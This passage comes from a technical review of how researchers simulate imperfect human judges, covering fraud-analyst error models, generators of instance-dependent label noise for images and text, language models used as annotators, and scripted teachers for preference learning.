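The experimenter has to limit d. At d = 1.5, the gap in the example reaches zero, and the analyst flags frauds and legitimate cases equally often. Beyond that point, the analyst would flag legitimate cases more often than frauds, and the two error probabilities would add up to more than 1, which Menon and colleagues' model rules out. Without the difficulty term, an analyst meets the model's condition on either every case or none, depending on whether β0 + β1 is negative.

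Real experts find some cases harder than others, but some signs of this would be consistent with the original formula. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) studied diagnosticians who rated the same mammograms or lower-spine images twice. The more the experts disagreed about a case at first, the less confident they were, and the more likely they were to change their own answers months later.

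The formula without d would also produce much of this pattern. When the chance of flagging a case is near one half, analysts with similar weights disagree, and each would often give a different answer on seeing the case again. A better test would group similar cases and check whether false alarms and misses rise together. This requires both positive and negative cases in every group, and reliable true labels for all of them.

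### Estimating an analyst's errors from one decision per case

In practice, a bank has a history in which one analyst decided each alert. DeCCaF estimates the analysts' error functions from such a history:

1. For a few months, send each alert to an analyst chosen at random. Record the features, the analyst and the decision.
2. Compare each decision with the true label and mark it right or wrong.
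3. Train a single model to predict whether a decision is right from the features of the case and the identity of the analyst. Give decisions on frauds a weight of 1 and decisions on legitimate cases a weight of λ, so that costly mistakes count for more.
4. For a new alert, run the model once for each analyst to estimate each one's chance of being right.

One decision per case is enough because the true labels are known. Without them, researchers need at least three labels per case to infer error rates from agreement. Here, each decision is evidence of the analyst's error rate on that kind of case, and the model combines it with the analyst's other decisions on similar cases. Because all analysts share one model, it can also use their colleagues' decisions.

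Random assignment also matters, because if a supervisor sent the hardest cases to the best analyst for reasons missing from the recorded features, that analyst would appear worse than they are.

The second step is easier in a simulation than in a bank, which may never learn whether an application it rejected was fraudulent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* addresses a related problem, in which recorded outcomes are an imperfect guide to what decision-makers care about. Its method estimates where experts would agree, even if only one expert assessed each case, and learns from expert decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest.

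A model trained to predict whether decisions are right or wrong does not separate false alarms from misses. In FiFAR, Alves and colleagues separated them by predicting four outcomes: false alarm, miss, correct rejection and correct acceptance. The estimate of ρ_0(x) is the probability of a false alarm divided by the combined probability of a false alarm and a correct acceptance. The estimate of ρ_1(x) is the probability of a miss divided by the combined probability of a miss and a correct rejection.

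These estimates are what the system needs to decide who should handle a case. Suppose that 10% of the alerts with certain features are frauds, and that the analyst from the worked example gives them a score of s = 0. With λ = 0.057, the expected costs per alert are:

- automatic acceptance: 0.1 × 1 = 0.100
- automatic rejection: 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.051
- the analyst: 0.9 × 0.119 × 0.057 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.033

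The alert should go to the analyst unless the analyst's time is better spent on another case. DeCCaF therefore gives the estimates for a whole batch to a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best overall assignment within everyone's workload limits.

### How DeCCaF performed

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF in six scenarios, which combined two alert thresholds with three values of λ. Each scenario had its own team of nine analysts with the same feature weights but different β0 and β1. The training data included about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. In the tests, each of the nine analysts and the classifier handled about a tenth of the alerts.

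They compared DeCCaF with random assignment and with a method that trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the best analyst still available. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, counting each miss as 1.

| Legitimate cases flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one miss | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate model per analyst | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
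| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, with an average reduction of 8.4%. Its lead was statistically significant in five of the six scenarios. In the first row, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the 25 test variations.

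That scenario shows how few useful observations one decision per case can provide. Because misses were expensive, the solved values of β0 and β1 produced analysts who missed about 3% of frauds. Misses made up 0.3% of their decisions, or about nine per analyst in the training data, which was too few for the models to learn when analysts miss frauds. In both scenarios with the most expensive misses, the models' rankings of which decisions would be right were worse than chance.

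The size of the team matters for the same reason. If the 50 analysts in FiFAR shared the same stream of alerts as the nine in DeCCaF, each would have made only about 500 decisions. This may help explain why modelling the analysts worked better than random assignment in DeCCaF but worse with FiFAR's mixed team.

Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the whole team together helps. Their comparison does not isolate that effect, because DeCCaF also optimises assignments over the whole batch, while the competing method assigns cases one at a time. The simulated analysts also suit joint modelling because they all lean the same way on the model's score and on age, and real analysts may have less in common.

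### What the formula leaves out

The simulated analyst has information that the model lacks, because the program starts from the true label and then sometimes flips it. If two applications have identical recorded features and s = 0, but one is fraudulent and the other legitimate, the analyst in the worked example flags the fraudulent one 73.1% of the time and the legitimate one 11.9% of the time. Nobody who saw only the recorded features could tell the two apart.

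In effect, the formula gives each analyst private information that is equally useful on every case, because the gap is constant. Real analysts get extra information unevenly. A phone call to the applicant might settle one case and add nothing to another. Mozannar and Sontag describe deciding when to defer without seeing the expert's extra information as the hard part of the task, and a constant gap makes that decision easier. A difficulty term that depends on something outside the recorded features would make the simulation more realistic in this respect.

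**Fatigue and learning.** The formulas have no variable for time, so a simulated analyst is as accurate on the last case of a shift as on the first, and does not improve with practice. Adding a term for hours worked, with the same sign in both formulas, would represent fatigue, and a term that falls with experience would represent learning. The estimation method would then also need data on hours worked and experience.

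In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study deferral to experts who change, such as clinicians, who work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. Their method updates its choices after each case, using only feedback on whether the chosen classifier prediction or expert was right. They test it on experts whose reliability drifts. For DeCCaF, Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly selected cases, which would reveal such changes and allow fair comparisons between analysts who normally receive different kinds of cases.

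**Shared mistakes.** The simulation draws each analyst's decision separately, so two analysts make the same mistake more often than chance only if the features make it more likely for both. Real analysts may also make the same mistake because they had the same training or were fooled by the same forged document. Suppose three analysts each miss 26.9% of frauds at s = 0. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fraud 1.9% of the time, and a majority vote misses 17.8%. If the same forgeries fool all three, both figures rise to 26.9%.

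This does not affect DeCCaF's average cost, because only one analyst sees each alert. But it would make second opinions and panels look better in a simulation than they are. A simple remedy is to draw one random number per case and add it to every analyst's formula.

Like the formula of Yan and colleagues, this one lets each feature only raise or only lower the error rate. Alves and colleagues warn that this design can exaggerate bias, since a weight on a feature correlated with age will affect older customers even if the weight on age is small.

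### Comparison with real reviewers

Neither FiFAR nor DeCCaF compares its simulated analysts with real fraud analysts. Alves and colleagues base the general design on studies of human decisions, which show that experts differ in skill, contradict themselves and respond to model scores. The specific numbers, such as an α near 4 or a 70% chance that a feature has no influence, are design choices. *FiFAR* states that simulated experts cannot replace real ones when training a system for actual use, and that researchers should prefer human decisions where suitable ones exist.

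*HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) is a newer simulator that generates decisions in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. Simulated users with different levels of expertise see an AI system's recommendation and either accept or override it. Each record includes the system's confidence, the user's reason for any override and the outcome. The analysts in FiFAR and DeCCaF also respond to a model's score, but the data contain only their final decisions.

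Data from real reviewers could test such formulas. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) presents assessments of 324 chest X-ray cases by 227 radiologists, who worked with and without AI assistance and with and without the patient's clinical history. Researchers could fit a formula to some of the readings and check how well it predicts the rest. They could also check whether false alarms and misses rise together on particular kinds of X-ray, and whether the clinical history widens the gap between the two error rates more on some cases than on others.

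## Generating training labels with errors that depend on the input

The fraud-analyst formula gives each feature a weight, which works when the features have a meaning, such as a customer's age. But a photograph has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel makes it easier or harder to label. Researchers who test training methods on images or texts therefore produce wrong labels in other ways. They start from a dataset whose labels they trust, replace some of the labels, and keep the originals so that they can count errors and measure accuracy.

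The replacement labels can come from random numbers combined with the features, from a trained network's uncertainty, from the mistakes of deliberately weak models, or from models that see a degraded copy of the input. Some researchers now use language models as annotators.

### Random projection of the features

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, published a generator that later papers have often reused. The experimenter chooses a noise rate τ, and the program does the rest:

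1. Draw a flip rate q for each case from a normal distribution with mean τ and standard deviation 0.1, cut off below 0 and above 1.
2. For every pair of a true class y and a wrong class j, draw a list of random weights w_yj, one per feature.
3. For a case with features x and true class y, compute a score x · w_yj for each wrong class j.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities that add up to q:

P(ỹ = j | x, y) = q × exp(x · w_yj) / Σ_{k≠y} exp(x · w_yk)

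5. Keep the true label with probability 1 − q, and otherwise pick a wrong label according to these probabilities.

The features enter the calculation only in step 3, after step 1 has fixed the chance of an error. Suppose a task has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and two photographs of cats both draw q = 0.2. If the first has a score of 1.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", it receives the label "dog" with probability 16% and "truck" with probability 4%. If the second has scores of −0.4 and 1.0, the probabilities swap. Both photographs have a 20% chance of a wrong label, even if one is sharp and the other is blurry.

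The flip rate q varies from case to case but is drawn independently of the image x. Averaged over q, the error function ρ_y(x) is the same for every case and class. The image affects only which wrong label a case receives when its label is flipped.

With two classes, the only wrong class receives all of q, whatever the features are. The label then flips with a probability that does not depend on x or y, which is uniform noise. On the 1,000 X-rays, this generator would put about four fifths of the errors on clear images, whereas the annotator in that example makes only a third of their errors on those images.

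Descriptions of the method often suggest that more depends on the input than actually does. Xia and colleagues label the projection step "generate instance-dependent flip rates", and *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), which reuses the algorithm, calls the result "strongly instance-dependent". This fairly describes which wrong labels appear. On a ten-class dataset, the cluster test of Wei and colleagues should detect the dependence, because different groups of similar images receive different wrong labels. But these data contain no pattern that would help a method find the cases people get wrong most often.

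The wrong labels also depend on the random weights, not on any resemblance between classes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the researcher rescales them to have mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 55, and the highest of the nine scores exceeds the next by about 30 on average. The formula then assigns almost all of q to one wrong class, which for a cat may well be "truck".

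Changing the random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws, changes the weights and the pattern of label errors. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* that the confusions between classes in a text dataset changed considerably with the seed.

The noise rate is easy to set, but the actual rate can be slightly higher than the nominal one. Xia and colleagues state that the flip rates have mean τ, but cutting off the negative values raises the mean when τ is small. A nominal rate of 10% gives about 12.9% wrong labels, and 20% gives about 20.6%. Above 30% the difference is negligible.

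The title of the paper refers to an idea that the generator does not use. Xia and colleagues argue that people recognise objects by their parts, and they approximate the transition matrix of each image as a weighted mixture of matrices, one for each part:

T(x) ≈ h_1(x)P^1 + h_2(x)P^2 + … + h_r(x)P^r

Here h_j(x) is the weight of part j in the image and P^j is the transition matrix for that part. They use this mixture to estimate the noise from the labels. The five steps above, which don't use parts, generate the synthetic noise in their experiments.

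Later versions add limits because, at high noise rates, a wrong label can become more likely than the true one, and even a large number of labels would then favor the wrong class. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) caps the probability of any wrong label at 0.9 times that of the true label. If a case has q = 0.6 and the formula gives all of it to "dog", the cap reduces "dog" to 36% and spreads the other 24% over the remaining classes. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) instead caps q. Neither change makes the flip rate depend on the features.

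### Noise near the decision boundary

People often mislabel cases that resemble another class. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) imitates this with a neural network that estimates how close each case is to the decision boundary, where the two most likely classes are equally probable.

1. Train a network on the clean labels. For each image, it gives a probability for every class.
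2. Draw a new label for each image from these probabilities and treat it as the true label. The network's probabilities are then correct by construction.
3. Find the most likely class u and the second most likely class s, and compute the margin m, the difference between their probabilities.
4. Change the label from u to s with a probability that falls as m grows.
5. Multiply all these probabilities by one constant, chosen to give the required noise rate.

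Step 2 rarely changes a label, because the network is usually almost certain. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the true label is u. For step 4 they use three formulas:

- Type I: (1 − m²)/2
- Type II: 1 − m³
- Type III: 1 − (m + m² + m³)/3

| Probabilities of the top two classes | Margin m | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% and 20% | 0.5 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
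| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 18.0% | 48.8% | 34.9% |
| 97% and 2% | 0.95 | 4.9% | 14.3% | 9.7% |

In this method, the features control the chance of an error. Under Type I, an image with a margin of 0.5 is nearly eight times as likely to get a wrong label as one with a margin of 0.95.

The scaling in step 5 can weaken this dependence. For example, if 800 images have a margin of 0.95 and 200 have a margin of 0.5, unscaled Type I noise produces about 39 errors in the first group and 75 in the second, an overall noise rate of 11.4%. To reach 20%, the experimenter multiplies both groups' error rates by about 1.75, which raises them to 8.6% and 65.8%.

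A noise rate of 35% would require an error probability of 115% for the ambiguous images, which is impossible. Even if all 200 of them were mislabelled, the other 150 errors would have to fall on images that are clear to the network. Zhang and colleagues tested noise rates of 35% and 70%, so many of their errors probably fell on clear images.

The formulas belong to a broader theory, which Zhang and colleagues state for two classes. Let η(x) again be the probability that the true label is 1. Their condition limits the error rate only where the true label is fairly certain:

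ρ_1(x) ≤ c₁(1 − η(x))^(1 + c₂) whenever η(x) ≥ ½ + t₀

A matching condition applies to ρ_0(x) where η(x) is low. If c₁ and c₂ are both 1 and t₀ is 0.2, a case with η(x) = 0.9 can have an error rate of at most 1%, while a case with η(x) = 0.6 can have any error rate. Earlier theories required the error rate to fall steadily with distance from the boundary. The weaker condition is more plausible for people, who may do well on one borderline case and badly on another.

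The experimenter knows which cases are ambiguous for the network but not why. The network may have low confidence on an image that any person would recognise. When they change a label, Zhang and colleagues always switch it to the second most likely class because this should harm a classifier most, not to imitate people.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, built a related generator for graphs, which are datasets that record links between cases, such as citations between papers. They were dissatisfied with its realism. When they based errors on a neural network's confidence, the pattern of errors reflected that network's peculiarities. The network was also overconfident. It gave nearly all the probability to one class, so its output contained little information about which classes resemble each other.

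One of their alternatives measures ambiguity from the features alone:

1. Average the features of all cases in a class to get the centre of that class.
2. Measure the similarity between each case and every centre, and rescale the similarities to sum to 1.
3. Give each case a weight equal to 1 minus the share of its own class.
4. Pick exactly as many cases as the noise rate requires, favouring those with high weights.
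5. Give each of these cases a wrong label, drawn in proportion to its similarity to the other classes.

For example, a case that belongs to the first of three classes and has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to them has shares of 75%, 17% and 8% and a weight of 0.25. A case from the same class with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 has a weight of 0.5, so it is about twice as likely to receive a wrong label, usually the second class. The noise rate is exact because step 4 fixes the number of errors in advance.

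### Imperfect models as raters

People label photographs without knowing the true label, so they don't choose when to make an error. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) reproduce this situation by training a pool of classifiers, which they call rater models, and using their answers as labels.

The method begins by dividing the dataset into five parts:

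| Part | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | true | training the rater models |
| Clean validation set | true | measuring each rater's accuracy |
| Noisy training set | from the raters | training the classifier under study |
| Noisy validation set | from the raters | choosing that classifier's settings |
| Test set | true | final evaluation |

The clean and noisy parts must not overlap, because a network would make few mistakes on the images it was trained on. Training the raters therefore uses up about half of the original training data. The validation set for the final classifier also has noisy labels, as it would in a project without access to the true labels.

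The remaining steps are:

1. Train 10 to 20 raters on the clean training set, varying their architecture and sometimes their learning rate.
2. Let every rater label every case in the noisy parts, always giving the class it finds most likely.
3. For each case, pick one rater at random and use its answer as the training label.

The probability of each label is therefore the share of raters who give it:

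P(ỹ = k | x) = (number of raters that answer k for x) / (number of raters)

If two of ten raters mislabel an X-ray, its generated label has a 20% chance of being wrong. With ten raters, this probability can only be a multiple of 10%, from 0% when every rater is right to 100% when every rater is wrong.

The formula does not include the true label, so the simulated raters give the same answers to two cases with identical features but different true labels. This suits a task where the annotator sees only the picture and has no private information. A simulated fraud analyst, by contrast, could partly tell the two cases apart.

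Each rater always gives the same answer to the same case, so all disagreement between raters comes from the lasting differences described earlier for repeat labelling. Gu and colleagues note that a researcher could instead draw each answer from the rater's predicted probabilities, which would make the raters inconsistent, as people are.

The experimenter controls the noise rate by varying the quality of the raters. For CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues trained pools of ten raters with the same learning rate and batch size but for different numbers of steps. The noise rate in the last row comes from Islam and colleagues, who measured it on the published dataset.

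| Pool | Training steps | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 80,000 | 11% |
| Medium noise | 17,000 | 19% |
| High-noise architectures, trained for longer | 12,000 | 33% |
| High noise | 5,000 | 48% |

The last two pools have the same architectures, so the extra training accounts for the drop from 48% to 33%. But the number of steps alone does not determine the noise rate. For CIFAR-100, the low-noise raters trained for 10,000 steps and the high-noise raters for 80,000, with different learning rates and batch sizes. An experimenter who wants a rate of 25% has to try several pools until one comes close, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation.

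Changing the noise rate this way also changes the kind of annotator. Raters trained for 5,000 steps may confuse classes that better raters separate easily, so a comparison of low and high noise may also reflect different patterns of error. With the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the same network determines the errors at every noise rate.

The method does not show why a rater made a particular error. A rater may mislabel a frog because of an odd background or because its training set contained few frogs seen from the same angle. But the labels come from several raters whose characteristics are known. Gu and colleagues record each rater's architecture, accuracy on the clean validation set, and amount of training, which they use as a stand-in for a person's experience. Researchers can use these records to test methods that take into account who gave each label.

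### Degraded inputs

The benchmark by Islam and colleagues makes the source of difficulty visible. It is called CILN, for corruption-induced label noise. Where Gu and colleagues weaken the raters, CILN keeps the same models and makes the input worse:

1. Choose a type of corruption, such as blur or missing values, and a severity level.
2. As an option called clean start, remove every case that any model in the pool mislabels before corruption.
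3. Apply the corruption to each remaining case x to produce a degraded version x̃.
4. Let each of the M models in the pool, called voters, give a probability for every class of x̃, and average the results:

p̄(x̃) = (f_1(x̃) + f_2(x̃) + … + f_M(x̃)) / M

5. If the training method needs a single label, pick one voter at random and use its most likely class.
6. Pair the label with the original x or with the degraded x̃.

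The choice in step 6 affects whether a wrong label looks like a mistake, as with the handwritten 5 that looks like an 8 once degraded. Pairing the label with x corresponds to an annotator who labelled a poor copy of an image that the researcher has in full quality. The error probability still depends on x, because degradation obscures some images more than others. Among the handwritten digits, rotation and slanting produced the most uneven errors, since their effect depends on the digit's shape.

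CILN has 90 settings, each a combination of one dataset, one type of corruption and one severity:

| | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST handwritten digits | Adult census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Settings | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Cases in each setting | 22,500 | 27,000 | 13,566 |
| Lowest and highest noise rate | 8.3%, 75.0% | 5.9%, 71.5% | 14.7%, 26.3% |

The photographs have 15 types of corruption, including fog, motion blur and low contrast, each at three levels of severity. For the digits, Islam and colleagues tried 37 combinations and dropped those with almost no effect. For the census records, they deleted values, added random noise, or multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake in units would. In one version, the chance of a missing value depends on the person's recorded sex, and in another it depends on the value itself.

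The voters were not perfect before the corruption, so some of the errors have nothing to do with it. The clean-start option removes these cases:

| Corruption of the photographs (severity 1 to 5) | Wrong labels, all cases | Wrong labels, clean start |
|---|---|---|
| Frost (1) | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| Snow (3) | 19.4% | 12.5% |
| Random pixel noise (3) | 49.2% | 44.7% |
| Glass blur (3) | 64.6% | 61.8% |

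Under mild frost, at least 70% of the errors fall on photographs that some voter had already mislabelled. Most of this noise therefore resembles that of Gu and colleagues, in which imperfect models mislabel ordinary images, more than it resembles noise caused by frost. The clean-start filter makes little difference under heavy corruption. It isolates the effect of the corruption, but it also discards naturally ambiguous cases, on which people tend to make mistakes, and can unbalance the classes.

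The corruption type and its severity are known exactly, but the experimenter cannot directly set a noise rate of 20%, because the rate depends on how the voters react. The experimenter has to choose among settings whose measured rates are close to the target. The same corruption can also affect datasets very differently. Changes in brightness barely affected the balance of labels for photographs but caused many handwritten digits to be labelled as one of a few classes.

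### Classes that attract errors

Severe corruption often causes many different images to be assigned to the same wrong class, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor. The table compares four CILN settings with the high-noise dataset of Gu and colleagues, all based on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the noise | Wrong labels | Attractor | Increase in its share of all labels | Attractor labels that are correct |
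|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak raters | 47.8% | truck | 8 points | 38.8% |
| Low contrast (5) | 47.3% | cat | 19 points | 26.2% |
| Random pixel noise (3) | 49.2% | frog | 22 points | 24.1% |
| Pixelation (5) | 58.2% | truck | 20 points | 27.3% |
| Glass blur (3) | 64.7% | frog | 30 points | 19.9% |

Frogs make up about a tenth of the original photographs. Under glass blur, about 40% of the images are labelled "frog", and only a fifth of those are frogs. Roughly a third of all images are therefore wrongly labelled "frog", and these make up about half of the errors.

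Handwritten digits with damaged pixels tend to be misclassified as 8s, and rotated ones as 2s. Missing values in the census data push predictions towards the larger class.

A person might make the same mistake with the 8s, but it is much less clear that a person would call a third of all blurred photographs frogs. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool of voters might produce different attractors. The models may tend to answer "frog" when an image has an unfamiliar texture. In that case, the corruption explains when errors happen, but the choice of wrong label comes from the models.

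Islam and colleagues measure instance dependence with a score called noise transition heterogeneity. For each case, they take the squared distance between its label probabilities p̄ and the average for its class, then average these distances over all cases. The score can fall at high severity, because the voters then give much the same answer for every image.

The score detects differences between cases, whether or not the features explain them. In the two-class version of the random projection, each case has its own flip rate, with a variance of 0.01, so the score would be about 0.02. That is close to the 0.016 that Islam and colleagues report for clean-start frost, even though the features would not predict the errors at all. A positive score therefore rules out class-conditional noise only if the researcher already knows that the label probabilities were computed from x.

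Every case in a CILN setting receives the same corruption at the same severity. Real collections are mixed, like the set of 800 clear and 200 blurred X-rays. An experimenter could imitate them by degrading only some cases and recording which ones. The record would also give a direct measure of each case's difficulty.

### Language models as annotators

For text, a language model can replace the pool of trained classifiers. The experimenter writes a prompt that lists the categories, submits it with each text, and records the model's answer as that text's label. This requires no clean training data, so the whole dataset remains available for the experiment.

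Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the cases in ten graph datasets. In a collection of history books, it labelled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East" because the religion originated there, but the official category was "World". A hurried person might make a similar mistake, though it is debatable whether the model's label is wrong.

The share of wrong labels ranged from 24.6% to 57.5% and was highest for a collection of children's books with 24 categories. A network trained on that collection's true labels reached only 49.6% accuracy, so the official categories are hard for any annotator to predict. Part of the model's apparent error rate probably reflects overlapping categories.

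Kim and colleagues took whatever noise rate the language model produced on each dataset and generated their other kinds of noise at the same rate.

They also repeated the labelling ten times on a collection of scientific papers, where the noise rate was 30.6%. With uniform noise at this rate, about 3% of the papers would be labelled correctly in all ten rounds and almost none would be mislabelled every time. But the language model mislabelled the same papers repeatedly. On average, a separately trained network was also most uncertain about these papers.

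Ye and colleagues asked Meta's openly available Llama-3-70b to classify the relationship between two terms in a sentence. About half of its labels were wrong. Its accuracy differed widely from class to class, and which classes it confused depended on how they were related. Three language models made similar confusions, which suggests that the pattern comes from the task rather than from one model's quirks. The similarity could also come from the models having learned from similar text, in which case they would be less independent than three people.

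Both studies show that the models' errors have a structure, but neither asked people to label the same texts under the same instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did so in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, each with a yes-or-no question about the content. Thirteen language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers followed identical written instructions to answer the questions. The students, who were also the researchers, did not discuss difficult cases, so that they had no information the models lacked.

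Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the students. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, not from errors by any one kind of annotator.

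One possible weakness is that they wrote the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited language models. They repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies and found the same pattern.

These results make language models look promising for simulating careful annotators. A panel of different models should disagree on many of the same texts as a panel of trained people, and an experimenter could increase the disagreement by leaving the instructions vague. Current models look poorly suited to simulating crowd workers, who agreed with the students much less than the models did. An experimenter who needs frequent errors would have to use older or weaker models, as Kim and colleagues did.

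Researchers have tried adjusting a single model instead. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) cites work by Pavlovic and Poesio, who found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, makes the simulated annotations more or less consistent. Another approach is to give the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. Raising the temperature makes repeated answers vary more, which resembles slips and guesses, while a persona is meant to produce lasting differences of view.

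Experimenters who use language models to generate labels still have to decide which of the models' errors to count. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors that come from ambiguity in the task, which are largely unavoidable, from random errors specific to the model. It estimates the ambiguity with a small test in which people label some of the same material. Without such a test, experimenters may count reasonable interpretations as mistakes in a simulated dataset.

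### Choosing a generator

The methods differ in what the experimenter can set and what remains unexplained. The fraud-analyst formula would have a "yes" in every column below, but it requires features with a clear meaning.

| Method | Does the error probability depend on x? | Is its cause known? | Can the experimenter set the noise rate? | Does it produce several annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
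| Random projection | No, only the choice of wrong class does | Yes, a random draw unrelated to the case | Yes, but low rates come out too high | No |
| Noise near the decision boundary | Yes | Partly: the network is unsure, for unknown reasons | Yes, by scaling | No |
| Imperfect models as raters | Yes | No | Only by trial and error | Yes, usually 10 to 20 |
| Degraded inputs | Yes | Yes for the degradation, no for the models' reaction to it | Roughly, through the type and severity | Yes, four or five |
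| Language models | Yes | No | Not directly | Yes, with several models, personas or repeated answers |

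## Simulated judges who compare two options

The generators described so far imitate an annotator who names the class of a case. In many datasets, the judge instead picks the better of two options. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons to train a program. In a typical experiment, a judge watches pairs of short clips of a simulated robot moving and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour in agreement with the judge's choices, and the robot then learns to raise its score. Developers train language models in much the same way, using pairs of answers instead of clips.

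Here the case x is the pair of options, the true label is the option with the higher true value, and an error is choosing the other option.

### Bradley–Terry as an error function

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have values v_A and v_B, then

P(judge prefers A) = σ(β(v_A − v_B))

σ is again the logistic function, and β sets how sharply the judge responds to differences. For a clip, the value is usually the total reward collected in it. A judge with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very large β never errs.

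The chance of choosing the worse option depends only on the gap between the two values:

ρ(x) = σ(−β|v_A − v_B|)

| Gap in value (β = 1) | Chance of choosing the worse option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |

The formula therefore describes instance-dependent noise. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with the gap in value between the two options in place of the gap between skill and difficulty. But a gap in value can't be negative, so the error rate never exceeds 50%, and the formula can't represent a pair that misleads most judges.

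Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, half with a gap in value of 0.5 and half with a gap of 3. The judge errs on about 189 of the close pairs and 24 of the others, a noise rate of 21%. Uniform noise at the same rate would put about 106 errors in each half. Choosing the worse option loses six times as much value when the gap is 3, so uniform noise would lose about 372 units of value, compared with 166 for the judge.

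A program fits the reward model by adjusting the scores until the formula gives the observed choices the highest possible probability. Errors that follow the formula help because their rate depends on the gap between the two options' scores. If judges split 62 to 38 on a pair, the best-fitting gap is ln(62/38) = 0.49, close to the real 0.5. If judges always knew the better option but gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, every pair would split 80 to 20, and the best-fitting gap would be 1.39 whether the real gap was 0.1 or 10.

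### The scripted teachers of B-Pref

Testing a training method may take thousands of comparisons per run, so researchers usually replace the judge with a program, called a scripted teacher, that knows the true reward. Early tests used a perfect teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with flawed ones. Each teacher departs from perfection in one way:

| Teacher | What it does | Do its errors depend on the pair? |
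|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 | Yes, on the gap in value |
| Myopic | Gives the reward k steps before the end of a clip a weight of 0.9^k | Yes, on when the reward came |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | No, this is uniform noise |
| Equal | Answers "equal" if the totals are within a threshold | It gives no wrong answers, but the pair decides when it answers "equal" |
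| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are below a threshold | It gives no wrong answers, but the pair decides when it declines |

The short-sighted teacher, Myopic, can err even on a pair that isn't close. In one ten-step clip, a robot earns 1 point on each of the first eight steps and then falls. In another, it earns nothing for four steps and then 1 point on each of the last six. The totals are 8 and 6, but Myopic gives later steps more weight, which makes the weighted totals 4.6 and 4.7. It therefore picks the second clip every time it is asked.

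Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with teachers who gave no wrong answers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the hardest walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better results than the perfect one. Comparing Mistake with Stoc does not isolate the effect of instance dependence, because Stoc's noise rate depends on the gaps and may differ from Mistake's 10%.

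### Human judges and close pairs

People seem to err more on close pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people watch pairs of clips of simulated robots and choose the clip that better met a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. The smaller the difference in true reward, the less often people chose the better clip.

The evidence from text is indirect, because nobody knows the true value of an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be chance, since the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five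 people judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a side. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two answers at least twice disagreed more often.

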